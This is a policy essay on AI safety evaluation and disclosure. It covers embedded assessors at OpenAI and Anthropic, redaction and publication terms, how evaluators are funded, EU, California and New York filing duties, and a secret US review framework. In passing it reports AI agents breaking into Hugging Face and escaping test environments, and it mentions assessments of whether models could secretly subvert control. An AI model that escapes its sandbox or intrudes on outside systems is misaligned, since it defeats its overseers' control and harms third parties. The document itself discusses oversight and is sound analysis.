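Apollo also cannot publish information from discussions with OpenAI employees unless it can confirm the information independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. If an engineer mentioned that a monitoring system had been switched off for a week, Apollo would have to find the logs or ask OpenAI for a statement. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could disclose the refusal and explain how it limited the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from published rumours, but it also gives the company some control over findings that rest mainly on what its staff say.

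METR's assessment at OpenAI is narrower than its work at Anthropic. It will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR can set its own priorities within that run. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR had proposed a broader survey of misaligned behaviour. The two have agreed in principle on a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, but not on its scope.

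The table's redaction and delay terms for OpenAI come from its announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), with Apollo's terms added.

| Arrangement | Scope | Access | Redaction | Delay | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | Risks, incidents and company practices | Close to that of Anthropic's risk staff, with three exclusions | Narrow categories fixed in advance; METR may dispute redactions publicly | METR's own proposal calls for timely publication | Anthropic has no veto |
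| OpenAI and Apollo | Whether models could secretly subvert control, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected models, training data and records; approved staff | Confidential information, but not for being unfavourable | OpenAI may request one | Two reports; staff remarks need proof or attestation |
| OpenAI and METR | Misbehaviour in one large training run | Versions of the model, its outputs and monitoring records from that run | Confidential information | OpenAI may request one | METR publishes independently |
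| OpenAI and Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Selected models, results, documents and staff, for six weeks | Confidential information | OpenAI may request one | No public results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| OpenAI and Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training | Internal models and systems | Confidential information | OpenAI may request one | Mainly serves OpenAI's researchers, with some findings made public |

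Critics quickly pointed out that this was less than Altman had pledged. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, noted that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read Slack, the company's internal messaging system. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

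Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI can in many cases approve the members of the assessors' teams. It can also withhold information from Apollo because of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.) Thezvi welcomed the agreements as a first step, since nobody had forced OpenAI to make them, but objected that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments.

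The rule about unapproved employees seems the most damaging. People with worrying information are often reluctant to be identified, and this rule alerts the employer before they have explained what they know. The timing makes it worse, because OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety researchers who worked closely with METR on an earlier investigation, apparently over how they shared information with outsiders. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, other employees may well have become more cautious.

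### The reports so far

METR has published two reviews of Anthropic's August risk report since the October announcement. The later one, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), concerns the use of AI to speed up AI research. METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Publishing such findings is useful because a developer has an obvious interest in deciding that it has not reached its own threshold.

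The terms of that review let Anthropic redact more than those it had announced three weeks earlier. METR states that Anthropic could redact any non-public information, not only information in a few predefined categories. The two sides may have settled the review's terms before the new arrangement. METR could still disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any finding depended heavily on the missing material, and it described every redaction that was important to its conclusions.

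METR had already tried something similar with several companies at once. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR stated that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. Because the four companies compete, their participation suggests that developers can accept such disclosures without much commercial harm.

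The reports from OpenAI's four assessors are still to come, but an earlier investigation suggests that the right to publish is less useful when evaluators don't have time to read the evidence themselves. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher from another non-profit, went to OpenAI to find out why. They initially had two days on site, later extended to six. There was so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than that of human researchers. Greenblatt later wrote that these agents' results often lacked key details or were wrong.

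### What developers have reason to keep secret

Anthropic says it doesn't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as details of training and computing power, is commercially sensitive. Both concerns are reasonable. If a public report includes a working jailbreak, readers can use it until the developer fixes the flaw. Publishing test questions can also make the test unreliable, because later models may learn the answers in training. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* argues for openness about the purpose and method of an evaluation. But according to UK AISI's summary, it accepts "selective disclosure" for sensitive data on weapons and hacking and for details of jailbreaks.

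Trade secrets are harder to deal with because information a company regards as crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to how risky its model is, as one person familiar with the negotiations told Reuters. For example, a company's training methods may be valuable to its competitors and may also explain why its model deceives people.

Evaluators can reduce the risk of leaks but not remove it. METR (2026) labels its documents and message channels with six levels of confidentiality, separates sensitive projects from one another and trains new staff with mock questioning. It also warns them against betting in public prediction markets on subjects they may have inside knowledge of. In August, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key to publicly available models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

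A developer can keep information secret while disclosing that it has done so, which is the better reply to the case for redaction. When METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the sabotage risks of Claude Opus 4.6 in March, it read the full text and then assessed the company's redactions, including how much Anthropic had removed and whether METR agreed with the reasons Anthropic gave publicly (METR, 2026). Readers of such a review learn whether an outsider who has seen the redacted material thinks the report's conclusion holds.

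Readers must still trust the evaluator, and other experts cannot check the reasoning behind a redacted passage. One remedy would be to send the full version to a second body that can keep secrets, such as a government institute. The reasons for withholding a passage from the public are much weaker when applied to a regulator, although regulators can leak too.

### Who pays the evaluator

An evaluator that is free to publish may still hesitate to offend a client. METR takes no money from Anthropic or other AI companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. Its funding comes from individuals, philanthropic organisations and public bodies, including UK AISI. It raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so at least one well-known organisation can operate without AI companies' money.

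Anthropic is paying Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, to test its models and safeguards. Anthropic concedes that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this field over five years. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation and no standard for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report.

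Tech Policy Press published a proposal for a common AI Assessment Fund. Developers would pay into it through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so evaluators would no longer depend on a single client. An evaluator's next payment would then depend less on any particular finding. But if developers still chose their own evaluators, as Anthropic and OpenAI do now, an evaluator known for harsh reports could lose work.

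### What a report needs to contain

A published report is little use if readers can't tell what the evaluator did. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a standard for reporting tests of models' chemical and biological abilities. They ask developers to disclose what each test measures, how the testers ran it and how the results informed decisions. If a system card gives a score but not the score that would have changed the developer's plans, readers have little basis for arguing that the developer should have acted differently.

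The Canadian institute adds that evaluators should state which risk they were testing for and what kind of user they had in mind. A test of what a typical customer can obtain from a model provides little evidence about what a skilled attacker could obtain over several weeks. The model's configuration also matters. SecureBio's refusal rates for GPT-6.2 Astra differed so much between tests with the filters off and tests with full protections that either rate alone would have misled readers.

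METR's conditions for its own work deal more with the relationship between evaluator and developer. The day before Anthropic's October announcement, METR proposed that developers should allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and that reports should disclose redactions and limits on access. By these conditions, Apollo's terms at OpenAI do well on redactions but poorly on private interviews.

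Governments are working on standards too. In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include Britain, the United States and the EU, issued guidance on evaluation, the *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026). None of these documents gives readers a right to missing information, so an evaluator or developer who leaves something out mainly risks criticism.

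### The halt to CAISI's public reports

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The following week, officials including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told CAISI, the American government's own evaluator, to stop publishing its assessments of models while the government put the order into effect. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story, cites people familiar with the matter for this. CAISI had already taken down its May announcement of new testing agreements at the White House's direction.

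CAISI kept evaluating models and working with other agencies, so the government still had information that was no longer available to the public, including other researchers and businesses choosing between models. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, asked the White House to let CAISI resume publishing, pointing out that its public work on the Chinese developer DeepSeek had warned American companies about security flaws. His letter appears in the Office of Senator Ted Budd's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026).

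The order gave security officials more influence. According to Budd's letter, it lets the director of the National Security Agency decide when to share assessments of models' hacking ability with developers and researchers. Developers, who had dealt with CAISI for years, therefore also stood to lose, and OpenAI lobbied for the centre to keep its powers. There is a fair argument for some secrecy, since a detailed account of what a model can attack may help attackers. That argument is weaker as a reason to withhold every assessment, including those of foreign models that anyone can download and test.

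CAISI's findings also became hard to trace through developers' reports. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* observed that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable listed several weaknesses found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. CAISI may have found less, or the companies may not have published what it told them. Outsiders cannot tell which, so they cannot judge whether CAISI is doing its job well.

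In November the centre, by then called CAISSI, had still not resumed publishing its research, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). It had no permanent director and a budget of $10 million, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Two former officials said the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared the White House might alter or mute findings to suit the industry, while others thought the connection could bring the centre more prominence and money.

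Some material on testing methods is public. In October Scale AI released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions developed with CAISSI, and reported testing about 30 models on it. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that models mostly answered even when they recognised that a question could have a harmful use. On 24 November the centre requested comments on draft guidance, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), about measuring how much a model adds to what a person could do without it. Such guidance helps other evaluators design tests, but it does not include CAISSI's findings on any particular model.

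### Reports to the board, and audits required by law

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that leading developers signed with Trump on 29 September 2026, creates another route for findings. Under it, outside auditors report to a committee of the developer's own board. Directors can question managers, demand repairs or delay a release, and the auditor can show them secrets it could never publish. This is better than reporting only to the safety team, whose managers may be the people the report criticises.

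The directors still answer to the company, however. If they accept a risk and the auditor's report goes no further, regulators and the public will not know that the auditor objected. The Associated Press noted that the administration had not said how it would monitor compliance with the Accord.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in early December Trump's Super Intelligence Force, the White House group that coordinates AI policy, gave developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to the deadline, and that minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies must choose their auditors a month before the standards are due. OpenAI has said that its four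 embedded assessments support its commitments under the Accord (ITPro, *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*), but an assessment of one training run is much narrower than an audit of a company's controls.

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require large developers to undergo independent audits every year, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Unlike the Accord, which developers can legally abandon, the audit is mandatory. Its value to outsiders will depend on how much of the auditor's reasoning reaches the state and the public. An annual report could also easily describe safeguards that a developer had already replaced. OpenAI, for example, launched GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra within eight months of 2026.

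## What developers must file with regulators

Large developers must file some documents with regulators on a schedule, whether or not a test has found a problem. The main duties come from the EU AI Act, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. Under all three laws, a developer that has filed everything on time can release its model without waiting for permission, and no regulator has to tell it whether the model is safe enough.

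### The European notice

The first EU filing depends on how much computation it takes to train the model. The AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", roughly a risk of large-scale harm, if its training takes more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model crossing this threshold or of learning that it will, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 52 AI Act Procedure*.

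Developers can usually tell early. A common estimate of the number of operations is:

6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^25 operations, just over the threshold. *Recital 112*, from the Act's preamble as published by Mishcon de Reya, notes that companies plan training carefully and allocate the computing power in advance. The two-week deadline can therefore pass before training begins.

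The notice must give the estimate and the method behind it, as PPC Land, a trade news site, reported from the Commission's guidelines. The developer can also use the notice to argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size. The Commission formally decides whether to accept that argument, but its decision determines only which rules apply to the model. If a developer doesn't file a notice and the Commission learns of the model another way, the Commission can itself classify the model as posing systemic risk.

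### The safety framework and the Model Report

Most of the detail on what developers must write down is in the code of practice, not the Act. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues drafted the code's safety chapter as independent experts (*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, 2025). Signing is voluntary, and the Commission accepts adherence to the code as a way to show compliance with the Act. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories, while xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta did not sign but must still meet the Act's requirements. Christoph (2026) notes in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that non-signatories can expect more requests for information.

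A signatory first writes a framework, a general account of how it manages serious risks. In it, the company sorts each risk into tiers and describes the protections it would need at each tier. The company also estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier reached so far, and states whether governments influence its release decisions. It must confirm the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before the model goes on sale. It must give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming the framework.

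The Model Report covers a particular model and is much more demanding. The company has to explain why it considers the risks acceptable, name the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail, and say whether outside evaluators influenced the decision. A regulator with a complete report should have a good idea which result would have stopped the launch.

The report also contains the results of all relevant tests, with at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each test. The samples can help the regulator tell whether the model was unable to do a task or refused to do it. The company must also describe its safeguards and their limits, and outline how it plans to develop the model over the next six months.

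The Model Report must also include reports by outside evaluators, but only as far as existing confidentiality agreements allow. A developer could therefore use its contract with an evaluator to keep that evaluator's report from the AI Office, though it would still have to include the relevant results in its own words. If no outside evaluator took part, the developer must explain why the code allowed that.

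Developers must give the AI Office the Model Report by the time the model goes on the market, without redactions unless national security law requires them. The code permits a delay of up to 15 business days if the Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith. A developer that delays must immediately send an interim report with its reasons for proceeding and any developments that change the wider risks. A model may therefore be on sale for three weeks before the regulator sees the full test results.

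Companies must also keep each Model Report current. If a company deliberately changes a model enough to undermine its safety justification, it must reassess the risks and update the report before it releases the change, then give the Office the updated report within five business days. When the justification weakens for another reason, such as an incident, the code's only deadline for the update is "a reasonable amount of time". Companies must update reports on the most capable models every six months, unless the model has not changed or a better one will replace it within a month.

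CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judged that the safety chapter goes far beyond current industry practice. Most of what signatories file never becomes public. Signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports where necessary, and the Office keeps the originals confidential.

### What the AI Office has done with its filings

Until August 2026 the Office could ask for information but not compel anyone to provide it. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* states that the Office had received information from developers over the previous year and held "technical compliance dialogues" with them. These are private conversations about how a company assesses and reduces risk. A developer can get the Office's reaction to its documents, but outsiders do not learn what it was.

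The Office was weak in that period. By May 2026 the Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic about Mythos without getting access to the model, while OpenAI had offered access to GPT-5.5 Cyber on its own initiative, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*.

The Commission's enforcement powers under the Act took effect on 2 August. The Office can now test a model itself if the developer's documents are insufficient. Christoph explains that it can also do so after a warning from its Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts. It can then require the developer to reduce a risk. A developer that ignores a request for information or gives a misleading answer can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

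The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers in Europe. In one set, the Office asked about security, outside testing and the monitoring of models after release. It sent another to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

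A complete Model Report should already cover outside testing. The Office may have found that some reports lacked detail, or it may have written to companies that did not yet have to file one. Developers have until August 2027 to make models they released before August 2025 comply, according to SCL's *European Commission issues guidance for general-purpose AI models under the AI Act*.

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said in an interview during a visit to Lisbon on 9 and 10 November that all the leading companies had replied and that the Office was analysing their answers (Diário de Notícias, *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*). On 6 November she had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about incidents in which their AI agents had escaped from test environments. Both companies had reported incidents, but Virkkunen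 complained that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026).

In early December the Commission was still assessing the two companies' replies to the Office's follow-up questions about what they had submitted. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that people familiar with the matter expected formal proceedings against both, perhaps within weeks. The Commission has not announced that it accepted or rejected any particular Model Report.

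### California's three documents

Under President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, the Commerce Department proposed requiring American developers to report regularly to the federal government on the training and testing of the largest models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the rule was final, and states have since set their own filing requirements.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it has applied since January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

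Such a developer must publish a framework on its website, follow it and review it every year. According to Brookings, the framework includes the company's internal governance, its plans for responding to incidents and its protection of unreleased models against theft.

The second document is a public report that accompanies each new or substantially modified model. Every developer covered by the law must state the model's intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the role of outsiders. According to the law firm Goodwin (2025), a system card can include all this, so the law mostly makes an existing practice mandatory. Another law firm, ZwillGen, notes that developers may redact trade secrets and material that affects cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

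The third document goes only to the state. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set, large developers send the California Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models used inside the company. The state receives the summaries through a confidential channel, and the law exempts them from public records requests, according to the bill digest on Plural Policy.

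This summary fills a gap in the European system, where a developer must file a Model Report only when it puts a model on the market. A company could use a powerful model internally for months before then, and OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face involved agents being tested rather than a product on sale. But California may not learn much from the summary. The law requires a company to summarize only the assessments it made, so a company that made few will have little to report.

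California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a violation. The Office of Emergency Services has no duty to reply to a summary or comment on a framework.

### New York's additions

The RAISE Act, as New York amended it in 2026, closely follows California's law. It uses the same thresholds and also requires large developers to publish a framework, report on each release and send summaries of internal risk. A company can probably use much the same documents in both states.

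Filings in New York go instead to an office for AI developers that the state has set up inside its Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. Large developers must register with the office, stating who owns the company and whom the state can contact, and they pay towards the office's costs. The office does not have to judge any model as part of registration. Still, a supervisor with its own funding and experience of examining banks may read filings more closely than an emergency agency with many other tasks.

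### One model under three laws

Suppose a company with revenue above $500 million plans its first very large model, called Heron. The company has signed the EU code and will sell Heron in Europe, California and New York. Heron will have one trillion parameters and train on 30 trillion tokens, which requires about 1.8 × 10^26 operations. If training takes 90 days at a steady pace, Heron will pass the EU threshold after five days and the American one after 50.

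The calendar is for a company that takes all the time it is allowed and sends its internal summaries at the end of each quarter. Incident reports have separate deadlines.

| Date | Event | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | The RAISE Act takes effect | Register with New York's office before working on Heron |
| 11 January | Managers approve the training run | Start preparing the EU notice, since they now know that Heron will pass the threshold |
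| 25 January | Two weeks after approval | Notify the European Commission |
| 1 February | Training starts | Publish a framework that satisfies California and New York |
| 22 February | Four weeks after the notice | Confirm the EU framework |
| 1 March | Five business days later | Give the AI Office the unredacted framework |
| 3 May | Staff begin to use Heron | Assess the risks of internal use |
| 30 June | End of the quarter | Send summaries of those assessments to California and New York |
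| 14 September | Heron goes on sale | Publish the release report for both states; send the AI Office the Model Report, or an interim one |
| 5 October | 15 business days after release | Send the full Model Report, if the Office allowed the delay |
| 14 March 2028 | Six months after release | Update a Model Report sent at launch, unless an exception applies |

The AI Office learns about Heron more than seven months before the launch, but it may not see test results until launch day, or three weeks after launch if it allows the delay. To raise an objection before the launch, it would have to use its dialogue with the company or demand documents early. California and New York learn about the risks of internal use in June, by which time staff have had the model for eight weeks.

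None of the recipients has to respond on any of these dates. If the company has heard nothing by 14 September, it may go ahead, but it must not tell customers that three governments have cleared Heron, because none of them has.

### What developers promise to tell governments

Most large developers had written safety frameworks before any law required them, and some included promises to inform governments. Anthropic promised in its 2025 policy to notify a US government body if a model needed more than the company's basic level of protection. Google DeepMind said only that it would "aim to" share information with the authorities if a model posed an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. That wording lets the company decide both whether the risk is material and whether to tell anyone.

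Companies' safety frameworks were often vague. Of the twelve that Stelling and colleagues scored in 2025, Anthropic's scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere's lowest, at 8%. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every point would have scored 54%. All twelve scored under 25% on defining how much risk the company would accept, which a government would need to know to tell whether a company had exceeded its own limit. Stelling and colleagues concluded that the frameworks worked better as internal tools than as a way for outsiders to hold companies to account.

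The laws correct some of this. The EU code requires criteria for acceptable risk and a log that explains every change to a framework. The log matters because companies have weakened some commitments without clear justification, according to Stelling and colleagues.

California's approach could discourage developers from making specific commitments. A developer can be fined for breaking its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. Promising to tell the government within two days of a certain test result therefore carries a legal risk that promising to "consider" telling it avoids, so lawyers will tend to prefer the second wording.

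### Should a filing get an answer?

Under these three laws, developers file information with the regulator but don't apply for a decision, so a regulator that doesn't respond has neither approved the model nor objected to it. It may have read the documents and found nothing wrong, or it may not have read them.

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the code, took part in the European system and reported incidents, and then apparently faced formal proceedings. Their incidents may well deserve an investigation, but a developer cannot tell from months of silence whether the Office considers its risk assessment adequate. Safeguards are also much easier to change before customers depend on the model.

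The public knows even less, because it can read the frameworks and system cards that California requires but not the full Model Reports or the summaries of internal risk. It also cannot see whether a regulator questioned them. Christoph warns that the European rules could produce paperwork that meets a legal requirement but gives no useful safety information. Outsiders would struggle to notice if that happened.

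The main defence of the arrangement is that requiring regulators to answer filings would turn filing into licensing. If developers needed approval, every launch would depend on how quickly officials could read hundreds of pages. Officials would also have a reason to refuse, since they would be blamed for a bad approval and get little credit for a good one. California had already rejected a heavier predecessor to SB 53, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024 after critics objected to what they saw as heavy-handed mandates. The law firm Fisher Phillips described SB 53 as a strategic shift. Bommasani and colleagues, whose report for Newsom came out between the two bills, summed up their approach as "trust but verify", meaning that companies disclose and others check.

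Limited staffing is also a reason to require developers to file reports without making them wait for regulators' approval. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting of the EU safety chapter urged the Commission to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people. They had assumed that 5 to 15 companies would have to file, and warned that hundreds of models might pass the computing threshold within a few years. An office without enough staff to read the reports could not approve models quickly, and approving them without a proper check would lead the public to trust them more than it should.

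That is a good argument against requiring approval, but a weak one against requiring any reply. A regulator could confirm within a fixed time that a filing had arrived and was complete, and publish the date, without taking a position on the model. The company could still launch on schedule. Customers would know that the documents existed, and a missing or incomplete report would be noticed within weeks.

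European law already lets regulators give a developer a more substantial answer, but only after the Office finds a serious systemic risk. The developer can then offer commitments to reduce the risk, and the Commission can make them binding and declare that it sees no grounds for further action. This is the closest thing to clearance in any of the three laws.

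## How the US government reviews a model and gives its answer

The US federal government gives developers an answer about some new models before release, although no law requires developers to ask for one. It does this under Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026 and a seven-page framework that it refuses to publish.

### What the order provides

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave officials 60 days to set up both a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack and a voluntary framework for reviewing the most capable ones.

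The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American electronic intelligence service, uses the measurements to determine which models count as **covered frontier models**. The director first consults several other officials, including the National Cyber Director, who coordinates cybersecurity policy from the White House. The order gives CAISI no role by name and includes its parent body, NIST, only among those to consult on the design.

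The order's threshold depends only on hacking ability. A model that was unusually good at helping with biological weapons but mediocre at hacking would fall below it, though CAISI could still test that model under its own agreements.

A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. The order does not name the official who replies, set a deadline or require a written answer. Officials share their assessments with developers and researchers only "as appropriate", so a developer could learn that its model is covered without learning which result put it over the threshold.

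The developer of a covered model can then give the government access for up to 30 days. This period ends when the developer plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", according to both the order's text and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). News reports often describe it instead as 30 days before public release. A developer that allowed the full 30 days and then ran a two-week preview for partners would release the model to the public about six weeks after giving the government access. The order has no provision for a review that is unfinished on day 30.

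The government and the developer choose the trusted partners together, with the aim of strengthening the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. Elsewhere, the order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as possible users of covered models. The order contains no criteria for choosing among candidates and no appeal process for organisations that the government turns down.

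The section expressly does not authorise "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, but the order preserves the powers that agencies have under other laws. Ten days after Trump signed it, the Commerce Department used one of those powers, export control, against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so a developer still waiting for an answer on day 31 could not sue under it.

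### How 90 days became 30

The administration first planned a longer review. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) on the May draft described access at least 90 days before public release, while the leaked text in Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* made 90 days the maximum. Technology companies pushed for 14 days, according to The Standard's *Who killed Trump's AI order?*.

Trump called off the signing on 21 May. He said he did not want the government to slow innovation, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The Washington Post reported that his former AI adviser David Sacks, along with Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, had talked him out of it in last-minute calls. Musk denied this, and Meta said Zuckerberg had spoken to Trump only afterwards.

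Axios's *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) cites a source who said Sacks then secured the 30-day window and a voluntary review, although others wanted a mandatory one. The licensing clause was probably not part of that bargain, because the May draft already had one. The 30-day window looks more like a compromise between 90 and 14 days than an estimate of how long testing takes.

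### What leaked from the framework

On 3 August a White House official said that the framework was complete. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*. The next day officials went through the final version with a somewhat larger group that included Meta and Nvidia, and told the companies that the White House would not publish it. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement.

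Axios' *Scoop* (2026) describes some of the framework's contents, based on accounts from people who knew what happened at the meetings. The framework covers closed models, whose developers keep the inner workings private, if they have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but it defines neither "state-of-the-art" nor "national security risk". This scope sounds broader than the hacking threshold in the order, but a developer without access to the classified tests cannot tell how the two relate.

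The framework excludes open models, which anyone can download and run. Nolan points out that these include the Chinese models that most worry the US government, from companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. A voluntary American review could do little about those models anyway.

During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it, and "employees" have limited access. Nolan takes "employees" to mean the developer's own staff. If so, the review would restrict internal use of unreleased models, such as the one involved in the break-in at Hugging Face.

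Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible. This makes developers less likely to launch a different version from the one tested, which was often a problem for outside evaluators. But the developer will then learn of any serious finding after it has planned its launch, when it has little time to fix the problem. A mixed group of officials conducts the review instead of a single agency, so the developer may also have to satisfy several bodies with different concerns.

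### What smaller developers object to

Developers who missed the meeting do not know what they would be agreeing to. Some may therefore decline to take part, industry sources told Semafor (*White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*). Companies that work with open models were unsure whether they could submit them.

Smaller and open-model developers also fear losing sales, because customers may prefer a closed model that seems to have government approval, even if an open one is just as safe. Others see an advantage in being excluded from review, because a company trying to catch up avoids the delay. Both effects are plausible, but a reviewed model will seem government-approved only if someone announces the review, and neither the government nor the developer has to disclose it.

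After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI and independent evaluators published long accounts of how the agents behaved. Protect Democracy, a non-profit suing to obtain the framework, argues in its *Complaint* (2026) that evaluators working on that kind of failure cannot know whether the government's review tests for it. They may duplicate work that officials have done, or wrongly assume that officials are doing it.

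### The government's reasons for secrecy

At first the White House gave little reason for not publishing the framework. The order classifies the hacking tests but not the framework. An official told Axios that the administration would not necessarily "broadcast" something just because it was unclassified.

The government gave legal grounds for withholding the AI framework documents only after a lawsuit. Protect Democracy requested them on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act, sued on 1 September, and later narrowed its request. On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director replied on behalf of four agencies that it had found 30 records totalling 60 pages and would release none of them. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the reply and the list of records that came with it.

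The government cited three grounds for withholding the framework: national security, a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, and the confidentiality of advice within the executive branch. It warned that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". The national security exemption protects classified information, which is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August, though the government may have classified the framework since then. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on any of these grounds.

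Another 28 records are messages to developers that identify trusted partners. The government said the names came from confidential customer lists. That is a reasonable ground for withholding the names, since thieves might target an organisation with early access to a powerful hacking tool, but it does not explain why the government cannot publish how it chooses the partners.

A columnist in Semafor's *View* defended the secrecy better than the White House did. The columnist argued that the government has good reason to keep what it learns private if the review mainly gives it a head start on new hacking abilities, for attack as well as defence. But the columnist conceded that nobody would accept secret tests for drugs or cars. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy "baffling" (Fortune, 2026).

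The strategic argument for secrecy is convincing for thresholds and test results but much weaker for the procedure, because a foreign spy would gain little from knowing which office answers a developer and how quickly. Protect Democracy requested information about the procedure, the partners and the legal basis, but not the classified tests.

### What OpenAI was told about GPT-5.6

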